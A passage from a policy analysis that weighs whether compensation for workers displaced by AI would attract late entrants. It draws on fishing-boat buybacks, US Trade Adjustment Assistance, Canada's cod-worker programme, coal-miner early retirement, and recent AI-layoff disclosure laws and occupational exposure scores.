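The best measurements come from GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a study of three programmes by the audit office of the US Congress. Between 1995 and 1998 the government bought 79 New England fishing boats for $24.4 million, or about $309,000 each. These boats had been taking about 19% of the region's catch of groundfish, species such as cod and haddock that live near the seabed. But many other owners held permits they weren't using, and the government did nothing to stop them from starting to fish. By 1998, 62 previously inactive boats had begun catching groundfish.

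These 62 boats replaced over two-thirds of the capacity of the 79 that left, measured by length, tonnage and engine power. But in 1998 they caught about 1.5 million pounds of groundfish, only a tenth of what the 79 had caught in 1996. *Paying People Not to Fish* (Loris, 2023), a policy brief that favours buyouts with better safeguards, quotes only the two-thirds figure, which makes the programme look worse than the catch records do.

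Some sellers also returned to the fishery. GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 participants, and nine had used the buyout money to buy another boat. Eight of those boats were catching groundfish in 1998, and their combined catch had risen from 0.8 million pounds under their previous owners to 1.5 million. GAO calculates that the newly active boats and the returning sellers had undone about 15% of the reduction in catch. In all, 26 of the 54 were still active in the fishery, which the programme allowed. Nine others had become mainly lobster fishermen, and lobster was also overfished in much of the region.

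GAO did not estimate how many of the 62 boats would have started fishing without the buyout, so its figures show that capacity came back but not how much of it came back because of the buyout. The figures also do not show that anyone acquired a boat or permit in order to sell it to the government. The owners of these boats already held permits, and they started fishing after the government had bought out their competitors.

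The number of inactive permits also doesn't show how many owners were waiting for a government payment. In 1996, no groundfish were landed under 691 of the 1,763 commercial permits in the New England fishery, and an owner did not have to catch fish to keep a permit. Loris argues that owners may hold on to inactive permits, and stay in business longer than they otherwise would, in the hope of a payment. This is plausible because waiting costs so little, but a permit is also worth keeping in case the fish recover.

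In the best-known story about anticipation, Norwegian boat owners had a preliminary plan to finance a buyout themselves, because the remaining boats would earn more, but dropped it when they learned that the authorities were willing to use public money. Loris presents this as a research finding, but according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a chapter in a book on these programmes, the evidence is anecdotal. Even if the story is true, it concerns who pays for a buyout, not how many people buy boats. The equivalent risk for an AI scheme is that employers would cut the severance pay they had intended to offer.

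Norway's experience is, if anything, evidence against the theory's worst case. In 1979 the government began giving grants to scrap boats or sell them abroad, and owners had many years to anticipate more. Yet the cargo capacity of the purse seine fleet, which catches shoals by encircling them with a net, stayed roughly constant for many years while profits per boat rose, as Hannesson (2004) reports in *Buy-back programs for fishing vessels in Norway*. Since the early 1970s the government had limited this fleet through licences that specified how much fish a boat could carry, so owners who expected a grant could not simply add capacity to collect more.

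Control over entry also explains the clearest American success. In 1998 Congress ordered the purchase of 9 of the 30 factory trawlers that caught pollock in the Bering Sea for $90.2 million, $75 million of it lent to the fishermen. Eight were scrapped, and the law barred the ninth from ever fishing commercially in US waters. The law also allowed new factory trawlers only as replacements for existing ones. The remaining owners formed a cooperative that guaranteed each member an allocation of fish. Because they no longer had to race each other for the catch, they voluntarily withdrew four more trawlers. A buyout in Alaska's crab fisheries also made removal permanent, financed by a loan of about $100 million that the remaining fishermen repay through fees. It removed 25 boats and 62 licences and permits, according to Loris.

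The fall in Washington State's salmon permits is weaker evidence of a successful buyout than it appears. Between 1995 and 1998 the state bought 827 permits for about $14 million, and the number of commercial permits fell from 2,476 in 1994 to about 1,530 in 1998. The programme had no rule against new boats, but catches fell by 40% over the same years and the fish became less valuable, so people had little reason to enter. GAO warned that many unused permits remained and that their owners might resume fishing if salmon recovered.

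What a buyout achieves also depends on who sells. Read and Buck found that the first to accept were usually the owners of the oldest and least efficient boats. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that in several programmes many sellers were near the end of their careers and would have left soon anyway. Government payments to these sellers for leaving are a windfall, like payments to the 900 adjusters who would have joined without a promise.

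Researchers have measured the return of inactive boats and past sellers, at least in New England, but the claim that people buy boats because they expect the government to buy them back rests mainly on models. Munro and Clark cite Jorgensen and Jensen, who argued from European experience that fishermen and their bankers learn to expect repeated schemes. But their conclusion that such schemes destabilise a fishery came from a simulation. The reasoning is strong, since owners would probably not ignore a likely payment worth most of the price of a boat, but the size of the effect in a real fishery is unknown.

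### Paying for past years

A government can announce a buyout without inviting new claims if it bases payment on a reference period, meaning years that have already passed. To sell a boat in the main New England buyout, an owner had to show that at least 65% of the boat's fishing revenue had come from the main groundfish species in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994. The programme began in June 1995, so nobody could qualify by switching to groundfish after hearing about it. The rule had no effect on the 62 inactive boats, because their owners weren't asking for money. A reference period limits only who can be paid, and although the regulator had stopped issuing new groundfish permits, owners could still start using the ones they already held.

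Other programmes used the age of the boat or the date of departure. Taiwan's programme of 1991 to 1995 bought only boats more than 12 years old, so no recent investor could have built one to sell to it. Italy's buyout of swordfish driftnets based payments partly on the year an owner joined the scheme, with less for those who joined late. This discourages owners from waiting for a better offer, which is a different problem from late entry. US fishery regulators publish control dates, which warn newcomers that they may not qualify for later rights.

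The American tobacco buyout of 2004 shows the uses and limits of a reference year when people can sell the right to payment. Since the 1930s the government had limited tobacco production by assigning quotas to farms. The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act, signed in October 2004, abolished the quotas. It paid quota owners $7 a pound and active growers up to $3 a pound, in ten annual instalments. It based the amounts on the quotas of 2002, so quota owners got no extra compensation for planting more tobacco in 2003 or 2004. Growers received $1 a pound for each year from 2002 to 2004 in which they had grown tobacco.

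The reference year fixed the number of pounds but not who owned them. Quota owners had to own the farm when the act became law, so someone who bought a farm in 2003 because a buyout seemed likely could be paid on its 2002 quota, though the seller would have asked a higher price for the same reason. The speculation didn't increase what the government paid, but it may have moved some of the money from long-standing owners to investors who were better at predicting what Congress would do. A worker such as a claims adjuster can't sell ten years of service to a newcomer, so a reference period for lost jobs can fix both the amount and the recipient.

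### From boats to jobs

Munro and Clark state that their argument would apply, with suitable changes, to human capital (people's skills and training). The basic mechanism is the same, since an expected payment offsets part of the likely loss in both cases.

Compensation for lost jobs would give people a much weaker reason to enter than boat buyouts do, though. An investor can buy a boat in a week with borrowed money, own several and leave them tied up in port. Boats in Munro and Clark's fishery have no other use, so the investor compares the expected payment with the full price of the boat, and it covers 85% of that. Someone who becomes an adjuster gives up time she could have spent working elsewhere, and she can hold only one full-time job at once. The $12,000 she might expect from a scheme in her first year would come on top of a $60,000 salary, so few people would choose the occupation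 for the payment.

Extra boats are also more wasteful than extra workers. The fifty-first boat in the invented fishery adds nothing to the total catch, which the regulator has fixed, and the fleet would be too large even without a buyout. An extra adjuster handles claims until the software arrives, so the country loses only the difference between the value of that work and what she would have done in another occupation, plus any training that becomes useless. Using the jump from 110 boats to 470 to forecast entry into threatened occupations would greatly overstate the problem.

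A boat buyer needs only a seller and, in some fisheries, a permit, but a worker needs an employer to hire her. This limits entry much as Norway's licences limited the fleet, but less dependably, because an employer can gain from the scheme. Suppose an insurer plans to automate a department and needs temporary staff until then. Applicants who expect $12,000 in compensation should be willing to accept $48,000 for a job that would otherwise have to pay $60,000. The insurer saves $12,000 per worker at public expense, and the workers are no better off. This is the employment case that most resembles buying a boat to sell to the government. A reference period that ended before the scheme was announced would prevent it, since the temporary staff would have no claim.

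The fishing evidence is also a poor guide to compensating workers, because buyouts mainly pay owners. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* notes that crew members are usually ineligible for payments, even when the public funds the programme. Crew who were paid received much less than owners. Under Italy's first clam buyout, owners received €130,000 for each boat, and each crew member who quit received €6,500. The evidence on re-entry therefore comes from people who owned an asset and could reinvest the proceeds. It shows almost nothing about whether deckhands took jobs on boats in the hope of a payment. Canada's programme for cod fishermen did support workers, but it is better compared with the transition funds.

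Re-entry also doesn't do the same harm in employment. A fisherman who sells one boat and buys another defeats the purpose of the buyout, which was to reduce the number of boats. An adjuster who loses her job, collects $30,000 and finds similar work at another insurer does no such harm, because the second insurer evidently needs her. The scheme may have paid her more than she lost, and she might claim again later, but both are questions about how much to pay.

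Fishing boats and jobs are most alike in that people may hold on to either to collect compensation, but the cost of waiting differs. A dormant permit costs its owner little or nothing, so he can wait years for an offer. An insurance adjuster who turns down another job to stay eligible for compensation gives up pay or prospects, and will usually do so only if she expects to lose her current job soon. Waiting would also cost workers little if a scheme paid for a qualification instead of a job. If the government promised $30,000 to everyone with an adjuster's licence, people who had left the work years ago would renew theirs, and others would take the exam with no intention of handling a claim. They would have no reason to do so if payment were based on months spent on an insurer's payroll.

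## What trade adjustment and transition funds show about entering and staying

Boat buyouts mostly paid owners, but governments have also paid workers directly when an industry shrank. The United States helped people who lost jobs to imports, Canada supported fishing communities after the cod stocks collapsed, and Germany and Spain paid coal miners to retire early. There is little evidence that these programmes drew people into shrinking occupations. The evidence is stronger that some workers stayed put while the payments lasted, though they usually had other reasons to stay too.

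### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) began in 1962 as part of a bargain. President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs, and unions wanted help for the people who would lose their jobs as a result.

To get benefits, a group of workers, or someone acting for them, first had to petition the government to certify that imports had cost them their jobs. If the government agreed, each member could apply. Under the 1962 law, petitioners had to show that American trade concessions were the major cause of their losses. The Tariff Commission, which judged the petitions, took "major" to mean the most important single cause.

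For more than six years, nobody received help from the US trade adjustment programme. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, counts 26 applications in that time, all unsuccessful. Richardson (1982), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974*, counts only six refusals but also finds no approvals. The first approval came in November 1969. By then the unions had lost faith in the programme, and in 1973 the head of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, called it "burial insurance".

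In 1974 Congress made the test much easier. Imports now had to "contribute importantly" to the job losses, but no longer had to be linked to a trade agreement. The Labor Department took over the decisions. The Senate Finance Committee's *Trade Act Amendments of 1981* (1981) describes the rules in force at the time. The weekly allowance was 70% of a worker's old wage, up to the average manufacturing wage of $289 a week, minus any unemployment insurance. Most workers could draw it for up to 52 weeks. To qualify, a worker needed at least 26 weeks of work for a single affected firm in the year before losing the job.

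Claims then rose quickly. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a history written for Congress, the Labor Department certified over 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. It certified half of them in the 1980 fiscal year, when car makers were laying off huge numbers of workers. The programme cost $1.6 billion that year.

In 1981 Congress cut the trade adjustment allowance to the level of unemployment insurance and delayed it until that insurance ran out. The Labor Department also became much stricter, certifying 14% of the workers who applied in 1981, down from 81% in 1980, although the legal test had not changed.

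Congress expanded TAA again in 2009, admitting service workers for the first time, and about 280,000 people were certified in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. But TAA had already missed most of the workers hurt by Chinese imports. It covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, or 390,000 in total, while Leibenluft cites an estimate that these imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

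Under the last full version of its rules, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid a weekly allowance only to people who had used up their unemployment insurance and were in training (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015*, 2021). Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and since then the government has served only workers in groups it had already certified.

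### Why TAA probably attracted nobody

The main evaluations of TAA compared people who had already lost their jobs, usually those who received TAA with those who received only unemployment insurance, so they can't show whether anyone joined a shoe factory or a car plant because of the programme. However, the payments and the odds of receiving them were so low that it is hard to see why anyone would.

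In the 1977 fiscal year, the government paid $148 million in allowances to 110,705 workers, or about $1,340 each. It certified 64% of the workers who applied. Suppose a woman considering a job at a clothing factory thought she had a 10% chance of losing it to imports within a year. Her expected allowance was then about $86 (0.1 × 0.64 × $1,340). The recipients in Richardson's survey had typically earned about $11,000 in the year before they lost their jobs, so $86 was less than 1% of a year's pay. A rival employer could have matched it by paying 4 cents an hour more.

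The payments were larger in 1980, at about $3,050 per recipient. If a worker expected a 50% chance of losing the job and knew that the department certified 81% of applicants, the promise was worth about $1,240, or 8% of a year's pay at the average manufacturing wage. That might have influenced a few people, but car makers were cutting staff and had few jobs to offer. Anyone who relied on the 81% rate would also have overestimated the promise's value the following year, when a lower approval rate reduced it to about $210.

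Even the 81% overstates the odds for workers in small plants. The Labor Department denied about 60% of petitions in 1980, according to GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982). Both figures can be right only if successful petitions covered far more workers than unsuccessful ones.

The strongest evidence against induced entry is that many workers did not know about TAA even after losing their jobs. GAO found that workers in the late 1970s waited an average of 488 days from losing their jobs to their first payment. Filing a petition took 221 of those days, government certification 112, workers' applications for their own benefits 87, and payment 68. The Office of Technology Assessment blames much of the delay in filing on workers who did not learn that the programme existed until months after their layoff, and who therefore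 can't have chosen their jobs because of it.

TAA's rules would not have kept out late entrants. A certification covered further layoffs at the same firm for two years, and a worker needed only 26 weeks there to qualify, with no cutoff for when they were hired. Someone hired up to 18 months after the government certified that imports were destroying jobs at a plant could therefore still collect benefits. This did little harm in factories that had stopped hiring, but the same rule would be riskier if applied to an insurer that hires temporary claims adjusters while it installs the software to replace them.

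### Waiting for the old job

Many TAA recipients did not move to new jobs because their old employers wanted them back. Surveys from the 1970s found that two-thirds of workers receiving allowances eventually returned to their old jobs. Richardson analysed interviews with 963 people who received their first TAA payment in 1976 and 538 who received only unemployment insurance. Most had lost their jobs about three years before the interviews.

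| | TAA recipients | Unemployment insurance only |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary layoff | 58% | 40% |
| Permanent layoff | 25% | 57% |
| Changed industry by the interview | 16% | 31% |
| Changed industry, among the permanently displaced | 68% | 68% |
| First spell out of work, among the permanently displaced | 42 weeks | 33 weeks |

TAA recipients were only half as likely to change industry (third row), but there was no difference among people who had lost their jobs for good (fourth row). Most of the gap therefore arose because more TAA recipients had a job to go back to, not because TAA kept people in declining industries.

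The last row is harder to dismiss, because permanently displaced recipients were at first out of work for nine weeks longer, as they might be if the allowance made them choosier. Richardson tested this explanation and others, including age, experience and industry, but none accounted for the difference. The timing also makes this explanation less likely, because the first payment usually arrived more than a year after the layoff, long after most recipients had found work. Recipients who expected a payment could have taken longer to search, but many did not know one was coming.

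Those who held out for their old jobs also had a good reason, because they were unlikely to find others as good. When interviewed, permanently displaced TAA recipients had earnings 8% lower after inflation than before their layoff, while the earnings of permanently displaced people in the comparison group were 18% higher. TAA recipients had been with their employers for nearly 12 years on average, and more than four-fifths belonged to a union.

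GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974 to New England* (1978) reports that some state employment officials thought TAA payments discouraged people from looking for work. But GAO also found that payments in New England were usually late and that most workers went back to the employers who had laid them off, so the officials' impression is weak evidence that TAA changed what people did.

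The car industry shows that a public payment can add little to support workers already receive. GAO's *Problems in Assisting Auto Workers* (1978) found that most of these workers were either back at work or willing to wait for recall rather than take another job. When TAA money finally arrived, much of it went to repay a company-union fund that had already topped up the workers' unemployment benefits while they waited.

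This evidence doesn't show what happened to the car workers who made up most of the 1980 surge. Critics in Congress used the recall figures to justify cutting the programme in 1981, but the surveys covered people who had lost their jobs several years earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that permanent job loss became common among experienced workers only in the 1980s. So a smaller share of the 1980 recipients probably returned to their old jobs, but we don't know how much smaller.

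Richardson also suggested, without data to test the idea, that TAA may have encouraged employers to use more temporary layoffs. Once the government had certified a plant, its workers could claim again whenever they lost work during the next two years, without a new petition. A manager facing a slow month could send people home knowing that taxpayers would cover much of their pay. The workers would stay attached to the firm, and a declining industry would keep more people than it needed.

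The later version of TAA appears to have helped people leave their old industries. Leibenluft describes a study by the economist Benjamin Hyman, who compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. The choice of investigator had little to do with the workers, so differences between the groups are likely due to TAA. Hyman found that participants were more likely to change industry and to move to places with better job prospects. By then the allowance generally required training, whereas only 4% of workers certified from 1975 to 1981 had entered any. Training kept people out of work while it lasted, which reduces its value, but it did not tie them to their old employers.

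### Canada's cod workers

In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland and Labrador, for what it expected to be two years. The fish did not recover, and closures spread to other groundfish. After several shorter programmes, the government launched The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS) in May 1994, which was planned to last five years and cost C$1.9 billion. Fishermen and fish-plant workers would receive an income if they trained for other work or took part in community projects.

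TAGS gave people no reason to take up fishing, because it based payments on past unemployment benefits. Human Resources Development Canada's *Evaluation of The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* (1998) explains that each person's weekly rate was the average of their benefits from 1990 to 1992, less 6%, which came to between C$211 and C$382. Someone who took a job in a fish plant in 1994 had no such record of benefits.

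Yet about 40,000 people qualified, when the government had planned for 26,500, according to the House of Commons fisheries committee. Most of the extra claimants already worked in the region. A plant counted as a groundfish plant if groundfish made up at least a quarter of the volume it processed, and anyone laid off there with enough past work could apply. Officials could not check whether a particular worker had ever handled groundfish, so people who processed other species or did other work at the plant also qualified.

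It was equally hard to tell who had lost a job because of the closure. Fish plants lay people off every year when the season ends, and in the records auditors examined, most participants had lost work at the same time of year for the past four or five years. Workers pressed for their plants to be on the official list, while some owners wanted to stay off it because they feared losing staff to the programme. Like induced entry, these claims raised the programme's cost, but a cut-off date would not have excluded them because the claimants had not changed occupation.

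The government also expected people to leave much faster than they did. It forecast that 10% of participants would give up their benefits each year and that 8,500 people would remain by 1999. By March 1997, after nearly three years, 0.5% in total had given them up, and 21,722 people were entitled to benefits until 1999.

The lack of departures explains about two-thirds of this error. If the 21,722 had left at the forecast rate, about 12,800 would have remained after five years (21,722 × 0.9⁵). The other third arose because more people than expected had long entitlements. Each participant who stayed for the whole programme cost about C$80,000.

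Few participants gave up the money, and they had good reason to keep it. The median participant's income in 1995, the program's first full year, was C$14,721, compared with C$14,668 a year from 1988 to 1991, before the closures. A fisherman could choose between his old income, paid regularly all year, and seasonal work that might not last long enough to qualify him for unemployment insurance. The government had meant to make the money conditional on training or other activity, but it dropped this requirement in late 1995. In 1996 it ended all help with finding other work so that it could keep paying income support.

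The evaluation is less bleak because it counted changes in how people earned a living, whether or not they gave up their benefits. It classed people as having left groundfish if they earned at least 80% of their pre-closure earnings from other work and relied no more on unemployment insurance than before. On this definition, 10,635 people, or 27%, had left by 1996. But about nine in ten of them had moved to other kinds of fishing or fish processing, and most of these were ready to return to groundfish if it reopened. Only 1,040 of those who had left had a main job outside the fishing industry.

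It is uncertain how much of this was due to TAGS. Many programme managers told the evaluators that the level or duration of the benefits discouraged people from leaving. Participants were also less likely to have a job in 1995 or 1996 than a comparison group of rural workers of similar age and education. But the comparison group had not seen its industry close. Among participants, 72% had not finished high school, half were 40 or over, and many lived in remote places with high unemployment. Their old jobs in unionised plants had paid C$10 an hour or more, while much other local work paid close to the minimum wage.

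People with longer entitlements were more likely to meet the test for having left groundfish, the opposite of what would be expected if generous benefits kept people waiting. Among those whose benefits ran to 1998 or 1999, 30% met the test, compared with 11% of those whose benefits ended in 1996. This doesn't show that long benefits helped, because longer entitlements went to people with longer work records, who may have had more chances in other fisheries. The government planned to study whether income support encouraged or hindered leaving, but cancelled the study in March 1997.

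Plant workers also feared that taking a job elsewhere would cost them their seniority if the fish came back, and fishermen feared losing their licences. Some employers wanted to keep their workforce and did not tell workers plainly how poor the prospects were. Where employers were clear, workers were much more likely to accept that they had to move on. TAGS did not create the fears about seniority and licences, but its income support let people act on them by waiting for years.

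### Age limits for coal miners

Governments that close coal mines have often relied on early retirement. In 2007 Germany agreed to end its hard-coal subsidies by 2018, and the last pit closed in December 2018. Underground miners could leave from age 50, and surface workers from 57, with a monthly payment for up to five years until their pensions began. In October 2018, shortly before most of Spain's remaining pits closed, an agreement there offered early retirement to miners who were at least 48 or had 25 years of service.

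A minimum age combined with a closing date excludes new recruits without a separate cut-off date. A German miner younger than 39 in 2007 could not turn 50 before the last pit closed, so the payment gave a school leaver no reason to take a job underground. But it gave a 46-year-old a reason to stay, because resigning for another job meant giving up the bridge to his pension that he would have qualified for in four years. A 51-year-old could leave at once and still receive it.

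The rules created these incentives, but the incentives alone don't show what miners did. Falling recruitment would not prove that the age limit worked, because young people also knew that the pits were closing. If miners in their late forties stayed, that could be because their employer still needed some of them to run the mines. Germany wanted an orderly closure without mass dismissals, so keeping experienced men until the end was part of the aim. An insurer replacing its adjusters with software might also want some of them to stay until the change is complete, but it could pay them a bonus for that itself.

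### Why staying is the larger problem

The rules that keep newcomers out can give incumbents more reason to stay. Work requirements, seniority lists and age limits favor people who are already there, and those people usually lose their claim if they leave early. The work requirement in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was too short to have much of this effect. Under The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS), participants could draw benefits for up to five years based on work they had already done, but only those who gave up the rest of their entitlement could get a bonus for taking a permanent job outside the traditional fishery.

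The government also bought back fishing licences under TAGS, and this gives the clearest measure of what it cost to get people to leave. *Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, an audit by the Auditor General of Canada, found that the buyback retired 478 licences for C$59.7 million. About 38% of the money, or roughly C$47,000 a licence, went on cancelling the sellers' future TAGS benefits, so the government was paying to undo an incentive it had created. The same incentive weakened its early retirement plan, which only 333 people accepted, partly because a fisherman could stay on TAGS for a similar income and keep his licence.

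Workers displaced by AI may have less reason to wait for their old jobs to return. Car workers expected to be recalled and cod fishermen hoped the fish would return, but an adjuster whose department has closed has little reason to expect it to reopen. Adjusters are also less likely to live in places with only one industry. The allowance could still slow their job search, especially if, unlike TAA, it arrived promptly and replaced most of their income.

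TAA and TAGS provide little evidence about the adjuster who turns down another job while she is still employed, because both paid people whose work had already stopped, and researchers studied what those people did next. The closest evidence is the licence buyback, in which people demanded compensation for a benefit they would lose by leaving. It suggests that a government that first promises money to people who stay, and later wants them to leave, will have to pay for both staying and leaving.

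## Deciding which job losses qualify

A government must decide which job losses qualify before it can exclude late entrants. It can require proof that AI caused the job loss (a cause test), pay people who worked in occupations on a published list, or cover every displaced worker regardless of cause. The choice affects how much a newcomer can expect to collect and which workers get nothing.

### Proving that AI took the job

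Trade Adjustment Assistance approved nobody for more than six years under its strict cause test, and job losses are easier to trace to imports than to AI. Imported goods pass through customs, and officials can ask a closed shoe factory's former customers why they stopped buying. When software takes over part of an insurance adjuster's work, the company that made the layoffs holds most of the evidence.

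The work also shrinks gradually, often alongside other changes. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims adjusters. Over two years it brings in AI software that lets each adjuster handle 25% more claims, and then it loses a client that accounted for 10% of its claims. It now needs 720 adjusters (900 / 1.25) and lays off 280. The software alone would have eliminated 200 jobs, and the lost client alone 100. If the scheme pays only when AI is the whole cause, none of the 280 qualifies. If AI has to be only the main cause or a substantial one, all 280 qualify, including 100 who would have lost their jobs anyway, and nobody can identify those 100.

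California's legislators changed this wording repeatedly while drafting SB 951, a bill on disclosing AI-related layoffs. An early version covered job cuts caused "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By June 2026 the phrase was "in whole" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The final text applies to layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by the technology (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). The invented insurer would have had to report its 280 layoffs under the first and last wordings but not under the June one. SB 951 does not provide compensation, but a compensation scheme with a cause test would need a similar phrase, and perhaps $30,000 a person would depend on its wording.

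People can also lose their jobs to AI when their own employer doesn't use it. If a rival insurer automates, cuts its prices and wins customers, the slower company's adjusters are out of work because of AI, even though their employer can truthfully report that it uses none. Trade Adjustment Assistance had a similar gap. Leibenluft notes that Congress didn't extend it to workers who made components for products that had lost sales to imports until 2002.

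### What employers have disclosed

In March 2025 New York's labor department added a checkbox to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. Employers must tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and name the technology. In a little over a year more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to The National Law Review. If each company had even a one in fifty chance of having cut jobs because of AI and reporting it, the chance of no ticks would be only about 4%. So either AI had almost nothing to do with large layoffs in New York, or employers weren't reporting it.

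New York employers don't have to disclose AI-related layoffs that are too small to require a WARN notice. A mass layoff must involve at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's staff, or at least 250 regardless of their share (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). An insurer that replaces two adjusters with software therefore doesn't have to file a notice.

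Employers now cite AI much more often when they announce job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced cuts and the reasons employers give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, which was about 5% of a much larger total. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) reports that insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record, and that Challenger's chief revenue officer named insurers among the companies now citing AI.

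A few large technology companies could account for many of the 142,393 cuts, so the national figures don't strictly contradict New York's zero. A likely reason for the wide gap is that a company may impress investors by announcing that it is reorganising around AI, but gains nothing by ticking a box for the state and may attract unwelcome attention. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, expects little from the New York form until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

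Compensation would change employers' incentives to blame AI for layoffs. If taxpayers paid $30,000 to each worker whose layoff notice blamed AI, ticking the box would cost the employer nothing and help the people it was letting go. It might also let the employer offer less severance. An employer that had to contribute would probably leave the box empty. So neither the zero in New York nor the 21% nationally is a good forecast of how many claims a scheme would receive.

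Newer laws require more detail. From July 2027, employers in California must list the job functions that the technology will take over whenever it causes a mass layoff. Such a list is harder to falsify than a tick box, and an official could compare it with what the laid-off workers did. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports similar advice from Challenger and the labour-market data firm Lightcast, which want companies' plans to name the work AI changes. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to address AI in their layoff notices. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, under which the Department of Labor would collect figures on layoffs linked to AI from companies and federal agencies, and publish them.

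None of this helps much with jobs that disappear because employers stop filling them, which is how most of the American losses seem to have happened so far. Earlier drafts of SB 951 would have made employers notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI, but the legislature replaced that requirement with a single state report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report each year on AI's effect on hiring (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Even a perfect report would show only how many posts an employer left empty, not which graduates would have filled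 them, so a compensation program with a cause test couldn't pay those graduates.

A cause test weakens the incentive for late entry because newcomers can't count on passing it. If a new adjuster expects the test to reject half of all genuine AI losses, her expected first-year compensation might fall from $12,000 to $6,000. But the test would also reject half of the incumbents who lose their jobs to AI, and the government can then lose the political consent it hoped to gain. Leibenluft describes a study of the 2004 US election by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, which found that voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where more workers had applied unsuccessfully for trade adjustment help.

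### Listing declining occupations

A list of qualifying occupations avoids arguments about individual layoffs, because an official only has to check that the worker's occupation is on it before paying. Leibenluft suggests a version in which workers in high-risk occupations or industries would qualify automatically once they lost their jobs. Others could presumably still apply by a slower route, so mistakenly leaving them off the list would delay their payment but not prevent it.

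Someone still has to decide which occupations go on the list. Most measures of exposure to AI start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. Researchers estimate how well AI can do each task or supply each ability, then combine the estimates into a score for the occupation. For the most widely used measure, Eloundou and colleagues collected judgments about tasks from people and the language model GPT-4.

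The results depend heavily on the method. Frey and Osborne, who rated whole occupations, put 47% of American jobs at high risk from computers. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn allowed for the variety of tasks within each occupation and found 9% to 14% across the rich countries of the OECD. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, review this dispute and propose a newer score for AI systems that carry out whole workflows. Their score for an occupation is

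Σ (w × CAP × COV × V)

added up over all its tasks. Here w is the task's importance, with the weights summing to 1. CAP is how well AI can do the task, from 0 to 1. COV is how far AI can do it without handing work back to a person. V is the level of adoption they expect in a given region and year.

Gupta and Kumar scored 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and office work. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 93.2% of them pass the threshold for moderate risk (0.35) by 2030. A list of qualifying occupations based on that threshold would include nearly every occupation in those fields, so it would do little to narrow eligibility. The occupations they single out, with scores of 0.43 to 0.47, include credit analysts and judges, though governments seem unlikely to lay off judges.

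Location alone can move an occupation across the qualifying threshold. With the values Gupta and Kumar assume, V in 2030 is 0.91 in the Bay Area and 0.69 in New York. An occupation that scores 0.43 to 0.47 in the Bay Area would score about 0.33 to 0.36 in New York for identical tasks, a range that straddles the threshold. COV falls by a quarter when a task involves personal contact, but the researchers detect contact by searching the task's description for words such as "negotiate". As they acknowledge, consulting clients after a sale to resolve problems therefore gets no deduction. These choices are reasonable in research, but they would be hard to defend to a worker who narrowly missed qualifying for compensation.

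A high exposure score also doesn't mean that an occupation will shrink. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compares exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034, and finds that occupations with similar exposure range from a projected fall of about 40% to a rise of about 40%. Among highly exposed occupations, information security analysts and statisticians are expected to grow, while telephone operators and word processors are expected to shrink. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, gives the example of radiology. About a decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but the job is now more popular than ever. A list of qualifying occupations based on his advice would have promised compensation to people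 in a growing profession.

The government could base the list on job losses that have already happened. That would avoid the radiologist's case, but it would delay the list, and a recession can also shrink an occupation for a few years even when AI plays no part.

Publishing a list also influences who enters the listed occupations. Suppose a jobseeker thinks there is a one in four chance that the government will count claims adjusting as an occupation hit by AI. The $12,000 in compensation she could expect in her first year is then worth $3,000 to her. Once she sees adjusters on the list, it is worth the full $12,000.

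A published list of qualifying jobs is also an official warning about layoffs. The warning will deter someone who has to train for years, because she has a lot to lose, but it makes the job more attractive to people who would lose less than the payment. Suppose someone can start with little training and would miss $10,000 in pay while looking for another job. Each time she is laid off and collects $30,000, she comes out $20,000 ahead. If the list persuades her that the chance of a layoff this year is 40% rather than 10%, the job becomes worth $6,000 more to her. This incentive is the strongest argument against attaching a large flat sum to a published list.

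### People who move from one declining occupation to another

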